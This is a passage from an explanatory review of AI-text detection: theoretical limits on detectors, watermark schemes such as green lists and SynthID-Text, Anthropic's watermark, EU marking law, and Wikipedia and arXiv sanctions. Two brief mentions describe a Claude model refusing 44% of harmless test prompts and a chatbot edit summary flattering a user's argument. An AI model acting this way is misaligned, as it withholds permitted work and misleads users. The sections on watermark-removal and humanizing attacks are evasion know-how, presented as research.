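Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, used this gap to limit the AUROC. The AUROC is the area under a curve that plots the detection rate against the false positive rate as the cutoff changes. At every cutoff, the detection rate is at most the false positive rate plus TV, and it can't exceed 1. The curve therefore has to stay under a line that starts at height TV, rises at 45 degrees and becomes flat at 1. The area above that line is a triangle with two sides of length 1 − TV, so

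AUROC ≤ 1 − ½(1 − TV)² = ½ + TV − TV²/2

| TV | Highest possible AUROC | Highest detection rate at a 1% false positive rate | Lowest error rate in an even mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.89 | 0.994 | 90% | 5.5% |
| 0.5 | 0.875 | 51% | 25% |
| 0.2 | 0.68 | 21% | 40% |
| 0.05 | 0.549 | 6% | 47.5% |

With a detector whose AUROC is 0.875, a school that accepts false accusations against only 1% of honest students would miss at least about half of the machine-written essays. Catching 90% of them at the same false accusation rate would require a total variation distance (TV) of at least 0.89 between human and machine text.

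The theorem is simple and correct. Sadasivan and colleagues use it to predict that detection will get harder as models improve, but this prediction also requires that better models have a smaller TV from human text. They tested this assumption on simulated text and on four sizes of GPT-2. For GPT-2, they sorted all tokens into five groups and found that the larger models produced sequences of groups closer to those in web text. But this sorting discards most of the differences between texts and can only reduce the TV, so the TV between the original texts could have grown without the test showing it.

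GPT-2 is also a base model. Post-training moves a model's style away from human writing, and Graphite found that GPT-6 Astra's vocabulary was further from human usage than the much older GPT-4.1's. A more capable model doesn't necessarily have a smaller TV, although someone can train or prompt it to imitate people more closely. A watermark increases the TV on purpose, so the ceiling doesn't rule out detecting one.

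### Many documents from one source

Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, replied that a detector often has more than one text to work with, such as a Twitter account's long history of posts. If human and machine posts differ at all in distribution, and the posts are independent, the TV between collections of human posts and collections of machine posts approaches 1 as the collections grow. Schnell points out that the two results are compatible. The ceiling depends on the TV of the text the detector is given, and a collection has a larger TV than a single post.

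Suppose a tell occurs in 10% of human documents and 20% of machine documents. In random pairs of one human and one machine document, the tell appears only in the machine document 18% of the time (0.2 × 0.9) and only in the human document 8% of the time. The other 74% of pairs are ties, which count half, so a detector that uses only this tell has an AUROC of 0.18 + 0.37 = 0.55.

In samples of 25 documents from each source, the machine's sample contains 2.5 more documents with the tell on average. The standard deviation of this difference is √(25 × 0.09 + 25 × 0.16), which is also 2.5. A normally distributed value with an average one standard deviation above zero is positive about 84% of the time, so the AUROC is about 0.84. With 100 documents from each source, the average difference is 10 and the standard deviation is 5, which gives an AUROC of about 0.98. A tell that is almost useless for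 judging one essay can therefore be strong evidence about an account with many documents.

The TV here is 0.1, so the ceiling for a single document is 0.595. The best detector in this example reaches only 0.55, although Chakraborty and colleagues write that the best detector reaches the ceiling for any two distributions. Sadasivan and colleagues proved the narrower claim that one can construct a machine distribution for which the best detector reaches the ceiling.

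The reply also needs a correction on how many documents a detector needs. Its main theorem gives a number proportional to 1/TV², so that halving the TV would quadruple the number. That is the worst case. According to *The Sample Complexity of Simple Binary Hypothesis Testing* (2024), another measure of distance, the Hellinger divergence, determines the number up to a constant factor:

H² = Σ (√M(x) − √H(x))²

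The number of documents needed is roughly proportional to 1/H². An inequality in *Simple Binary Hypothesis Testing under Local Differential Privacy and Communication Constraints* (2023) puts 1/H² between 1/(2 × TV) and 1/TV². If TV is 0.1, 1/H² is between 5 and 100. The next table compares three tells with that TV.

| Human documents with the tell | Machine documents with the tell | 1/H² | AUROC, 1 document | AUROC, 25 documents | AUROC, 100 documents |
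|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 10 | 0.55 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| 10% | 20% | 50 | 0.55 | 0.84 | 0.98 |
| 50% | 60% | 99 | 0.55 | 0.76 | 0.92 |

A writing habit that people almost never have is a much more useful tell than a common one, even when the gap between human and machine rates is the same in percentage points. Even with a rare habit, reliable detection requires a minimum number of documents. A theorem in *Advancing Machine-Generated Text Detection from an Easy to Hard Supervision Perspective* (2025) implies that, in the simplest case of n independent documents, the AUROC is at most 1 − ½(1 − TV)²ⁿ, where TV is the total variation distance between human and machine text. If TV is 0.1, no tell can reach an AUROC of 0.98 with fewer than 16 documents.

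Chakraborty and colleagues also tested the idea on news articles and Wikipedia paragraphs, and report that a simple classifier's AUROC rose from 0.73 with one text to 0.97 with two. The independent evidence from a second text doesn't explain a jump that large. If the scores followed bell curves, an equally informative second text would raise the AUROC only to about 0.81. The classifier for pairs may also have benefited from more training examples, since the same passages can form many pairs.

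### Which people, and whose documents

All of these calculations compare machine text with a human distribution, but that distribution varies from person to person. In the worked example, every human document had the same 10% chance of containing the tell. Suppose instead that half of all people never use it and the other half use it in 20% of their documents, as the machine does. The average is still 10%, and one document still gives an AUROC of 0.55. But a detector that counts this tell can never separate the second half from the machine, so its AUROC levels off at 0.75 as it sees more documents.

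Differences between people can also help detection. Suppose half of all people always write "while", the other half always write "whilst", and a chatbot picks one at random each time. A single use doesn't show whether a person or the chatbot wrote it, because the total variation distance (TV) between the chatbot and people as a whole is 0. Ten uses by one author would usually be enough to tell, since a person would use the same word every time. The theorem about independent samples doesn't cover either case, because one person's documents are not independent draws from what people write on average.

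*AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* (Garland, 2026) applies the TV inequality to each student separately. If the TV distance between a student's writing and the chatbot's is at most δ, the detector's false positive rate for that student must be at least its detection rate minus δ. Suppose 10% of students are within 0.05 of the chatbot and the detector catches 80% of machine essays. It must then flag at least 75% of those students' honest essays, or at least 750 of every 10,000 honest essays overall. If the university instead caps the false positive rate at 1% for every student, the detector can catch at most 6% of machine essays.

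The theorems are sound, but nobody has measured how many students write that much like a chatbot. Garland calls the numbers illustrative and defends them partly with estimates of the TV for human writing as a whole. But a small distance for a group doesn't mean its members are individually close, as Garland says in the appendix. In the "while" example, the pooled TV is 0, yet each person is 0.5 away from the chatbot.

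The inequality also works in reverse. If a detector catches 97% of machine texts and flags 1% of human ones, at most 0.01 / (0.97 − 0.05), or 1.1%, of human writers can be within 0.05 of the machine. Pangram did at least that well on the everyday texts Jabarian and Imas collected. Students who write in a second language, or to a strict format, could be closer to the machine than the people who wrote those texts.

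If a chatbot writes only half of an account's posts, the tell in the worked example appears in 15% of the posts instead of 20%, and a detector needs about 87 posts instead of 25 to reach an AUROC of 0.84. *Hidden Human-Like Nature of Machine-Generated Texts* (2026) proves that, similarly, a detector needs more sentences from a single machine text as the number of human-like passages in it grows.

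Sadasivan and colleagues object that a teacher can't ask for many essays per assignment, and that sentences in one document depend on each other. Chakraborty and colleagues' second theorem allows for some dependence but requires more text. *Robust Detection of LLM-Generated Text under Contamination* (2026) proves a theorem for text in which each word depends on earlier ones and someone has altered part of the result. In simulations, limiting each word's effect on the score helped detect altered sequences that the ordinary score missed. However, the simulations used known probabilities for both human and machine text, which real detectors don't have.

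### What a detector's failure leaves open

The best possible detector would divide the probability that a machine writes a given text by the probability that a person does. Researchers can calculate the first probability for machines they can query. In *Total Variation Distance Estimation in Autoregressive Models*, Price, Tian and colleagues (2026) use queries to estimate the total variation distance between two language models, and they can even measure the distance between two programs that run the same model. But no one can query the human population for the probability of an essay, so real detectors have to use substitutes.

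Detectors' results therefore give only a lower bound on the TV. A detector that catches 97% of machine texts and flags no human ones shows that the TV is at least about 0.97, apart from sampling error. As Garland stresses, a detector that does no better than guessing doesn't show that the TV is small, because it may be a bad detector. *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails* (2026) describes detectors that score near the top of a benchmark but fail on other kinds of text or other generators because they learned quirks of the benchmark.

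Even an AUROC below 0.5 is evidence of a difference. In the experiments by Nicks and colleagues, one model lowered GPTZero's AUROC to 0.06. Reversing GPTZero's verdicts on that model would give an AUROC of 0.94, which requires a TV of at least 0.65 by the ceiling formula. In the experiment by Rivera Soto and colleagues, StyleDetect had an AUROC of 0.96 on a model trained against another detector, which implies a TV of at least 0.72.

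Training that changes a model only slightly can't remove a large distance between its text and human text. Nicks and colleagues penalized the divergence D between the new model and the original. A standard inequality, which *Machine Text Detectors are Membership Inference Attacks* (2025) also uses, limits the total variation distance (TV) between the two models to √(D/2). If D is 0.02, they are at most 0.1 apart. If the original was 0.97 away from human text, the new model must be at least 0.87 away, even if its score on one detector now matches that of human text. The inequality gives no guarantee once D reaches 2.

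Some differences between human and machine text are real, but no practical detector can find them. Computers choose words using pseudorandom numbers, and a short starting value, the seed, completely determines those numbers. A model can therefore produce far fewer texts than its probabilities suggest, which in principle puts the total variation distance (TV) between human and machine text close to 1. Sadasivan and colleagues argue that no detector could exploit this in a reasonable time without knowing the seed. They prove that the ceiling on detection performance still holds for detectors with these limits, with a negligible correction.

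### Losing every tell without becoming human

TV includes every difference between human and machine text, even those too small for a reader to notice. In the earlier example, "the" makes up 6% of the words in human text and 5% in machine text, a gap that readers would hardly notice. If each word were independent, counting "the" in a 1,000-word article would give an AUROC of about 0.84. Four independent features of that strength would give about 0.98, just as quadrupling the number of documents did for the tell. The actual figures would be lower, because real word counts vary more from topic to topic and features overlap with one another. But software could still easily recognize a model that had lost every habit a reader can name.

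Two distributions can differ even when every word has the same frequency in both. Suppose "delve" and "moreover" each appear in 10% of human texts, but never in the same one. A machine also uses each word in 10% of its texts, but always together. A detector that checks each word's frequency separately finds no difference, yet the total variation distance (TV) is 0.2. A detector that looks for the pair would catch 10% of the machine's texts without flagging any human ones.

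Scores for overall style have the same problem. *Beating the Style Detector* (2026) compared unassisted human writing with AI versions, some of which imitated the writers' own styles. Versions closer to a person's natural style were harder to detect, but a classifier still separated all of them from the human texts better than chance. Its AUROC was 0.952 for the imitations by Claude Opus, while text length alone gave only 0.517. Matching the average similarity had left other differences in how the texts were distributed, which the classifier could use.

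## Watermarks and other records of origin

Detectors rely on unplanned differences between human and machine text, but a company can also add a difference on purpose. A watermark is a statistical pattern in word choice that a company adds while its chatbot writes. Only someone with a secret key can check for it. Companies can also store what their chatbots write, or attach a signed note to a file. All three methods record provenance, meaning where a text came from and what tools handled it, and they work even if the text reads exactly like a person's.

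### Counting green words

In *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023), Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues describe a watermark that sorts words into "green" and "red" ones. A model normally gives every token in its vocabulary a score, converts the scores into probabilities, and picks the next token at random according to those probabilities. The watermark adds three steps before the pick:

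1. A program combines the previous token with the secret key and uses the result to start a random number generator.
2. The generator puts a fixed share of the vocabulary, γ, on a green list and the rest on a red list.
3. The program adds a constant, δ, to the score of every green token.

Suppose a green word and a red word are equally likely to come next. With δ at 2, the odds of the green word become e² to 1, or about 7.4 to 1, so the model picks it 88% of the time. But if the red word was 99.9% likely, as "Obama" might be after "Barack", its probability only falls to 99.3%. The watermark therefore acts mainly where several words are likely. The lists change at every token, so the model doesn't develop a favorite word like "delve" that readers could learn to spot.

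To check a text, someone with the key recreates the lists and counts the green tokens, g, among all T tokens:

z = (g − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

A person writing without the key would use about γT green tokens by chance, and the denominator is the standard deviation of that count. If γ is 0.5, such a person's 200-token text should have about 100 green tokens, with a standard deviation of 7.07. A text with 130 has a z of 30/7.07, or 4.24. Kirchenbauer and colleagues use a cutoff of 4, which requires at least 129 green tokens here. The false positive rate at that cutoff is about 3 in 100,000.

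In their test, a small base model wrote 200-token news passages that had about 160 green tokens on average, and the detector caught 98.4% of the passages. Most of those it missed were predictable, including near copies of human text that the model had memorized.

Researchers have to estimate an ordinary detector's false positive rate from samples of human writing, and the rate can differ between groups of writers. For a watermark detector, the rate can be calculated from the random lists. If machines wrote 2% of 10,000 texts, this test would flag about 197 machine texts and, on average, 0.3 human ones. In the first section's example, with the same share of machine texts, a text containing the favored word had only a 34% chance of being machine-written. This comparison assumes that all the machine texts come from the watermarked model, since the key can't detect text from any other. Repetition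 can also distort the result because the same pair of tokens always gets the same color, so Kirchenbauer and colleagues recommend counting each repeated phrase only once.

### How SynthID-Text hides the mark in chance

Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text was the first text watermark in a chatbot with millions of users. *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024) describes how it picks each token through a knockout tournament. The key and the four preceding tokens give every candidate token a random score of 0 or 1 for each round. With three rounds, the model draws eight candidates from its usual probabilities, possibly with duplicates, and pairs them off. The candidate with the higher score for that round wins each match, and a random choice breaks ties.

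This need not change the model's word choice on average, as a single round with two candidates shows. Suppose the next word has a 60% chance of being "overcast" and a 40% chance of being "grey".

| Scores from the key | How often this happens | Chance that "overcast" wins |
|---|---|---|
| "Overcast" 1, "grey" 0 | 25% | 84% |
| "Overcast" 0, "grey" 1 | 25% | 36% |
| Both the same | 50% | 60% |

In the first case, "grey" wins only if the model draws it twice, which has a probability of 0.4 × 0.4, or 16%. Averaged over all the cases, the other word's chance of winning is 60%, the same as its original probability. But the winning word has an average score of 0.62, while a word chosen without the key would average 0.5. A detector with the key averages these scores over all tokens and rounds, and a high average suggests that the watermarked model wrote the text.

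If "overcast" had a probability of 99%, the winner's average score would be 0.505, so the signal would be about 24 times weaker. Dathathri and colleagues note that training on human feedback can make a model's choices more predictable. The training that gives chatbots their recognizable style can therefore also weaken a watermark's signal.

To test whether watermarking affected quality, Google sent some Gemini users' questions to a watermarked model and an equal number to the ordinary one. Over about 20 million responses, the rates of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings differed by 0.01% and 0.02%, which was not statistically significant. These ratings are crude and could miss a slightly worse word, but people who compared answers to 3,000 questions side by side also had no significant preference on any of five aspects of quality, including grammar and correctness.

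In *Watermarks Without Verification*, Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday (2026) independently tested Google's published code on two open models. They compared each watermarked answer with an ordinary one, and compared two ordinary answers generated the same way except for the random starting value. The detection rates in the table are for a false positive rate of 1%.

| Measure | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.1-8B |
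|---|---|---|
| Change in perplexity of prose | −0.3% | −0.3% |
| Programs that passed their tests, without → with watermark | 61.4% → 61.8% | 63.8% → 60.7% |
| Prose detected at 200 tokens | 39% | 39% |
| Prose detected at 400 tokens | 59% | 56% |
| AUROC, prose at full length | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| AUROC, code at full length | 0.55 | 0.57 |

The watermark affected prose no more than a new random starting value did. Llama's programs were slightly worse with the watermark, and chance is unlikely to explain the difference. The watermark was almost undetectable in code, and at least a quarter of the programs were identical, character for character, with and without it.

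Detection in prose was also much weaker than in the green-list test, despite a far more lenient cutoff. This is partly because SynthID-Text was in the mode that preserves the model's probabilities, which gives a weaker signal than shifting them. Chatbots' answers are probably also more predictable than a base model's. The team used a simple average of the scores, while Google also supplies a trained detector that may catch more. *TextSeal* (2026) avoids that detector because the detector's estimates depend on the texts it learned from. A test with a calculable error rate is safer when a false positive could mean a wrongful accusation.

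### What editing does to the mark

In the green-list method, replacing a token makes its color random and also changes the list for the next token. Suppose a 200-token passage has 160 green tokens, and an editor replaces 50 tokens that are not next to each other. About 100 positions then have a random color, so about 50 of them are green. The other 100 keep their 80 green tokens, for a total of about 130. The z-score falls from 8.49 to about 4.24, which is still high enough for the detector to flag the passage.

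If a full rewrite leaves only 108 of 200 tokens green, z is 1.13, and about one human text in eight would score at least that high. But some of the watermark remains, since 54% of the tokens are green instead of 50%. At that rate, a text of 2,500 tokens would reach a z of 4. Whether a watermark can still be detected after a paraphrase therefore depends on the length of the text as well as how much the wording has changed.

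Watermarks can survive rewording and editing, but they are harder to detect in predictable text. In *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models* (2023), people reworded watermarked passages, and the detector still identified almost all of the reworded text after about 800 tokens. In *Robust Distortion-free Watermarks for Language Models* (2023), Kuditipudi, Thickstun and colleagues tested a different scheme on two base models. They could detect the watermark in 35 tokens of text even after randomly editing 40–50% of the tokens. An instruction-tuned model gave more predictable answers, and they detected only about a quarter of these, even though the typical answer was longer, at about 100 tokens. Both studies used older models.

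SynthID-Text's pattern depends on the previous four tokens instead of one, so each edit disturbs more of it. Nemecek and colleagues conclude from earlier research that such watermarks generally survive light editing, become much weaker when a second model paraphrases the text, and don't survive translation.

### The argument that no strong watermark is possible

Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023) prove in *Watermarks in the Sand* that, given two assumptions, no watermark design can solve this problem. They call a watermark strong if nobody with limited computing power can remove it without clearly lowering the quality of the text. A weak watermark only has to survive certain changes, such as copying or a limited number of edits.

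The first assumption is that an attacker can judge whether a text answers the prompt as well as the original does. The second is that the attacker can make small random changes that often preserve quality, and that a series of these changes can turn any good answer into almost any other good answer in a reasonable time. The attacker does not need the key or any knowledge of the watermarking method.

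The proof relies on the detector's low false positive rate. A detector that rarely flags unmarked text can flag only a small share of the good answers to a prompt, so someone who can reach a nearly random good answer will almost certainly reach one it doesn't flag. This answer doesn't have to mean the same thing as the original. For an essay on any novel, a different essay that would get the same grade is enough.

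Zhang and colleagues also tried such an attack on three watermarks. The average z-scores ranged from 3.5 to 8.2 before the attack and from 0.7 to 1.6 after it. GPT-4 rated the altered texts only slightly worse than the originals, but the reported ratings cover only texts on which the attack succeeded.

In *Sandcastles in the Storm* (2025), Harel-Canada, Erol and colleagues tested whether the two assumptions hold. After hundreds of changes, language models could still match every altered text to the right one of two starting texts, so the changes had not produced anything close to a random good answer. The best automated judge of quality scored 77% against human judgments. The attacks removed the watermark 26% of the time, but human checks showed that they did so with quality intact only about 10% of the time.

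These results show that the attacks were unreliable with the models and judges of the time. They don't contradict the theorem, which covers only attackers who meet its assumptions. Zhang and colleagues expect those assumptions to become easier to meet as models improve. Harel-Canada and colleagues point out that the theorem matters only for attackers whose model is much weaker than the watermarked one, since anyone with an equally good unmarked model could ask it for a new answer.

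### Anthropic's watermark

In August 2026 Anthropic announced that all new Claude models would watermark their text worldwide. Its *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) describes the method as a version of SynthID-Text that changes only the source of the randomness behind each word choice. The company has not disclosed the settings. By November it had also added text watermarks to several older models, including Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 5, according to its *How Claude marks AI-generated content*.

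A detected mark is evidence that Claude probably processed the text at some point, but it doesn't show whether Claude wrote the text or heavily edited someone else's. The absence of a mark is weaker evidence, since the text could come from a person, another company's model or an older Claude model. The text could also be too short for a mark to be detected, or someone could have rewritten it. Factual statements leave little room for a mark because they limit the choice of words. After "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia", only "Mathematica" is correct. Anthropic acknowledges that code generally carries less of the watermark than other text.

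Watermarks are hardest to detect in human text that a chatbot has edited. When Claude proofreads an essay, it copies most of the words, so the watermark can exist only in the few it chose. The table uses the green-list formula because Anthropic's settings are secret, and it assumes that 80% of the words the chatbot chose are green.

| Text | Tokens | Tokens the chatbot chose | Expected green tokens | z |
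|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short message written by a chatbot | 40 | 40 | 32 | 3.8 |
| Lightly edited human essay | 1,000 | 100 | 530 | 1.9 |
| Heavily edited human essay | 1,000 | 300 | 590 | 5.7 |
| Lightly edited human manuscript | 10,000 | 1,000 | 5,300 | 6.0 |

With a cutoff of 4, the detector would miss the message written entirely by a chatbot and flag the manuscript that a person wrote 90% of. A high z means the pattern is unlikely to be due to chance, but it is a poor measure of how much of the text the chatbot wrote.

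Most people can't check for the mark. Anthropic describes its detection service as a private preview. Regulators, law enforcement, the media, fact-checkers, independent researchers, educational organizations and civil society groups in the EU can apply, as can businesses that need to check their own Claude output to comply with the law. Stellman confirmed on November 20 that the general public still had no access (*Claude Watermarks Your Words, and You Can't Check Them (Yet)*, 2026).

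Desyatirikov did not have the detector, so *Watermark Claims Under Test* (2026) looks for indirect signs of a watermark. It uses an existing test in which a model completes a sentence with one of four words. If the model is watermarked, its preference should depend on the few tokens before the choice. Ten versions of the test found no sign of a watermark in Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic says it watermarks, possibly because SynthID-Text skips any context it has already used. If Claude's software counts the user's prompt as used context, the watermark would be off for the words the test checks.

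In a redesigned test, the model had to assemble a long number before choosing a word. The number's last digit shifted Fable's preference by up to 57 percentage points, compared with 7 and 12 points for Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 5, two models without watermarks. But the result was inconclusive under the rules fixed in advance, because Fable refused 44% of the requests and the refusals depended on the digit. The preference of an open model without a watermark also shifted, by 59 points.

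The best evidence came in November, after Anthropic had listed Sonnet 5 as watermarked. The same prompts now shifted its preference by 47 points instead of 12, in a pattern much like Fable's. An existing model would not develop a natural preference for certain digits from one month to the next. Haiku 4.5, which Desyatirikov also counted as watermarked by then, still showed no clear shift. Anthropic's support page lists three kinds of marking for newer models but only one of them for Haiku 4.5. Only Anthropic's detector can determine whether a particular answer is watermarked.

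### What European law requires

Anthropic introduced the watermark to comply with Article 50 of the EU's AI Act. *Watermarks, Watermarks Everywhere, and not a Stop to Think?* (Edwards, 2026) explains that paragraph 2 requires the output of generative systems to be "marked in a machine-readable format and detectable as artificially generated or manipulated". This duty falls on providers, the companies that supply the systems. The law firm Slaughter and May says that deployers, the organizations that use them, have a separate duty to disclose deepfakes and AI-generated text published on matters of public interest.

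The duties took effect on August 2, 2026. Systems already on the market by then had until December 2 to start marking their output, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026). Companies don't have to mark content that was in circulation before August 2, though another firm, Cobalt, notes that the European Commission recommends it where feasible. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the Luxembourg business federation FEDIL.

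A Code of Practice sets out steps for complying with the EU AI Act's marking and labelling rules. The European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026) describes the code as voluntary. About 190 organizations had signed it by the end of July. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the section for providers, according to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic To Mark Claude Text & Files Under EU AI Act Code*.

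The law requires marking to be effective, robust and reliable "as far as this is technically feasible", taking into account costs and the state of the art, so a watermark doesn't have to be impossible to remove. The Code has companies prepare for "plausible real-world threats", and Edwards doubts that the existence of a removal tool puts Anthropic in breach. But a standard that depends on feasibility is hard to enforce unless someone measures what is feasible. Delbianco, Tohmé and Acciarri (2026), in *Watermarking*, propose certifying a watermark before release, signing each detector report and recalibrating the detector afterward, without promising that the mark will survive every attack.

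Companies that signed the Code don't all take the same approach to watermarking text. Google has watermarked Gemini's text since 2024, but keeps verification inside its own products. OpenAI developed a text watermark and dropped it in 2024, after a company survey found that almost 30% of ChatGPT users would use the chatbot less if its text were watermarked. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* reported in August 2026 that OpenAI's marking efforts focused mainly on images and audio.

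Open-weight models are harder to watermark because SynthID-Text and the green-list method work in the software that picks each token, and whoever runs the model controls that software. Meta or Mistral can watermark text from their own services, but Dathathri and colleagues acknowledge that it is difficult to enforce a watermark on copies that other people run. Researchers have also built watermarks into the weights by training models to produce them, though further training might weaken these watermarks, as it weakens other learned behaviors.

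### Objections and replies

Anthropic's announcement drew protests from thousands of people online, and some canceled their subscriptions. In *Anthropic's 'Watermark' Text Adulteration in Claude Is a Perversion of Writing*, Gruber (2026) objects to the effect on prose quality, arguing that no two synonyms mean exactly the same thing and that a model should choose the best word every time.

The reply to Gruber's complaint about quality is that chatbots already choose at random among likely words, and a watermark like SynthID-Text can leave every word's average probability unchanged. The green-list method, which Gruber describes, does shift the probabilities. Even with SynthID-Text, they stay the same only on average over many keys or contexts, and with one fixed key, repeated answers to the same question become more alike. Outsiders also can't compare Claude's text with and without the mark,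 so they can't check the company's claim that quality is unaffected. Gruber also makes a complaint that no measurement can answer, which is that users accept compromises over speed and cost because they benefit from them, but the watermark serves someone else.

Critics also fear that the mark identifies users. Anthropic denies this, and the published method carries no message. But a company could give each customer a different key and then check whose key matches a text. Nemecek and colleagues point out that no outside test could distinguish this from a single shared key, so proving either the accusation or the denial would require an independent audit of the keys.

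Control of the keys also matters to accused writers, because anyone who disputes a result has to rely on a detector that belongs to the company whose model supposedly produced the text. Nemecek and colleagues propose accredited audits, published error rates, and a way to dispute results that doesn't depend on the company alone. With some watermarks, anyone can check for the mark using a public key, but only the company can create it. However, people trying to remove a mark could test their attempts against a fully open detector. A secret key doesn't rule out false accusations, because someone can spoof a watermark by putting a company's mark on text that its model didn't write.

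Writers who use Claude for editing worry that the mark will label their work as AI-generated. The law exempts systems that provide an "assistive function for standard editing". Edwards replies that this exemption makes marking unnecessary but doesn't forbid it, and that the real problem is what other people infer from a mark. This reading of the law is fair, but it does little to help a novelist whose publisher treats any mark as proof that AI wrote the book. Nobody has published how often Claude's detector flags human-written text that Claude has edited.

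### Stored copies, signed files and drafts

Krishna and colleagues propose that companies store their chatbots' output, which doesn't require altering the text. A company can then search its collection for passages close in meaning to a suspicious text, so it can often find the original even after someone has paraphrased it.

Dathathri and colleagues note that checking text against a record of chatbot output requires large-scale storage and coordination between companies, and raises privacy concerns because companies have to keep and search users' conversations. The record also can't cover models that people run at home. A match doesn't show who wrote the text first. If a student has a chatbot proofread an essay, the company's record will contain a nearly identical version, and someone would also have to look at what the student sent to find out that the student wrote it.

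Under the open standard C2PA, software adds a cryptographically signed note to a file's metadata, saying which tool made or processed the file. Anyone with a compatible program can read the note and check whether someone has tampered with it. Anthropic attaches these notes to images and other supported files, and offers a free checker. This evidence doesn't depend on statistics or the length of the content. But the note is stored in the file, so it is lost when someone copies text into an email or takes a screenshot. Edwards therefore considers C2PA good for images but impractical for text.

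Writers can also keep their own records, such as dated drafts, notes or the version history that many word processors save. These can show how an argument developed over several days, which neither a watermark nor a file signature can do. But they can't prove where the ideas or sentences came from, because a person can retype a chatbot's answer and revise it by hand. A log of every keystroke would be harder to fake but much more intrusive.

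| Record | Survives copying and pasting | Survives paraphrasing | Who can check it | What a positive result supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watermark | Yes | Partly, in long texts | Usually only the company and those it admits | One company's model chose some of the words |
| Stored output | Yes | Often | Only the company | A similar text passed through its chatbot |
| Signed file metadata | No | No | Anyone with a compatible tool | A certain tool made or processed the file |
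| Drafts and version history | No, but the writer keeps them | Does not apply | Anyone the writer shows them to | The document developed over time |

A writer with no drafts and no access to a detector can't use any of these records to answer an accusation. The absence of a mark wouldn't help much either. If a detector with a false positive rate near zero catches 39% of a model's 200-token texts, and half of the texts being checked come from that model, a text without a detected mark still has a 38% chance of being machine-written.

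## What happens where institutions judge authorship by style

Most teachers, editors and prize judges can't check for a watermark or search a company's stored chatbot output. When they suspect that a machine wrote something, they have only the text, perhaps a detector score, and whatever the writer can show them. Some texts contain traces of a chatbot that people can check without judging style, such as a reference to a paper that doesn't exist or a leftover phrase like "Here is your Wikipedia article on". Often, though, the only evidence is that the text reads like a chatbot's, and that evidence weakens as tells fade.

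### What outdated tells cost

Suppose students hand in 10,000 essays and chatbots wrote 2,000 of them. The table compares three ways of deciding whom to accuse.

| Method | Right accusations | Wrong accusations | Machine essays missed | Share of accusations that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector that catches 95% and wrongly flags 1% | 1,900 | 80 | 100 | 4% |
| Same detector after humanizing cuts its catch rate to 40% | 800 | 80 | 1,200 | 9% |
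| Reader with outdated tells who catches 15% and wrongly flags 10% | 300 | 800 | 1,700 | 73% |

The rates in this example are invented, but humanizing reduced GPTZero's detection rate by about as much in Jabarian and Imas's test. Humanizing lets more cheating go undetected, but the detector still wrongly flags the same 80 honest students. The reader who relies on outdated tells wrongly accuses 800. Picking 1,100 essays at random would be only slightly worse, leading to accusations against 880 honest students and 220 who cheated.

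Even specialists can rely on outdated signs of AI writing. In *Why is AI obsessed with the em dash?* (Drucker, June 2026), a researcher who studies how to detect AI text in résumés named "delve into" as a sign. In July, The Economist reported that the models it tested no longer used "delve". Drucker also describes how social media users accused Nike in May of using AI because a post about a tennis player contained an em dash. The post also had the pattern "This isn't just history", which is better evidence than a dash, though advertisers wrote that way long before chatbots.

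### Wikipedia's rules for deleting text and punishing editors

Wikipedia's editors let administrators delete some AI-generated articles without the usual week of discussion. According to Slashdot's *Wikipedia Editors Adopt 'Speedy Deletion' Policy for AI Slop Articles*, an article qualifies if it contains a leftover chatbot phrase or fabricated citations, such as beetle research cited in an article on computer science. Wikipedia's advice page on signs of AI writing says that neither the stylistic signs it lists nor a high detector score is enough for this kind of deletion.

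One of the qualifying phrases, "Up to my last training update", is now on the page's list of historical signs, dated 2022–2023. So hard traces go out of date too. When chatbots stop producing the phrase, the rule flags fewer machine texts, but it doesn't start flagging people, who hardly ever wrote it. New traces also appear, such as a June 2026 edit summary that began "Claude responded:" and went on to praise the persuasive last sentence of the user's own argument.

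404 Media's *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content* reports that on March 20, 2026, the editors went further and prohibited using language models to write or rewrite articles, with a few exceptions. Repeat violators can lose their editing rights permanently, though they can appeal. But SiliconANGLE (2026) also quotes the policy's warning that "some editors may have similar writing styles to LLMs". Sanctions require more than stylistic signs, so editors should look at the contributor's earlier edits and whether the text meets Wikipedia's content rules.

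The rules for removing text are looser. Under Wikipedia's guideline on presumptive removal of AI-generated content, editors can undo many of a person's contributions without reviewing each one. They can do this if the person has been inactive, has been blocked for AI use, or has agreed to the clean-up, or if other editors reach a consensus that removal is appropriate. The contributions must also match the timing and pattern of edits that were very likely machine-written.

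Nobody confirms who wrote each passage, and some human work is probably removed. But anyone can restore the text after checking its sources and taking responsibility for it. The editors also judge a series of edits, which is much stronger evidence than one paragraph.

### Sanctions on arXiv

In May 2026 arXiv announced a one-year ban for authors whose submissions contain "incontrovertible evidence" that they didn't check a chatbot's output. FlowingData (2026) reproduces the statement by Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's computer science section. The policy allows chatbots, but each author is fully responsible for the paper's contents, "irrespective of how the contents were generated".

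The examples in CERN Courier (2026) are all hard traces, including references to nonexistent papers and leftover chatbot remarks, such as an instruction to insert the actual results. An algorithm helps arXiv find suspect papers, and readers can report others. After the ban, some authors must submit peer-reviewed work, typically three times, before the restriction ends.

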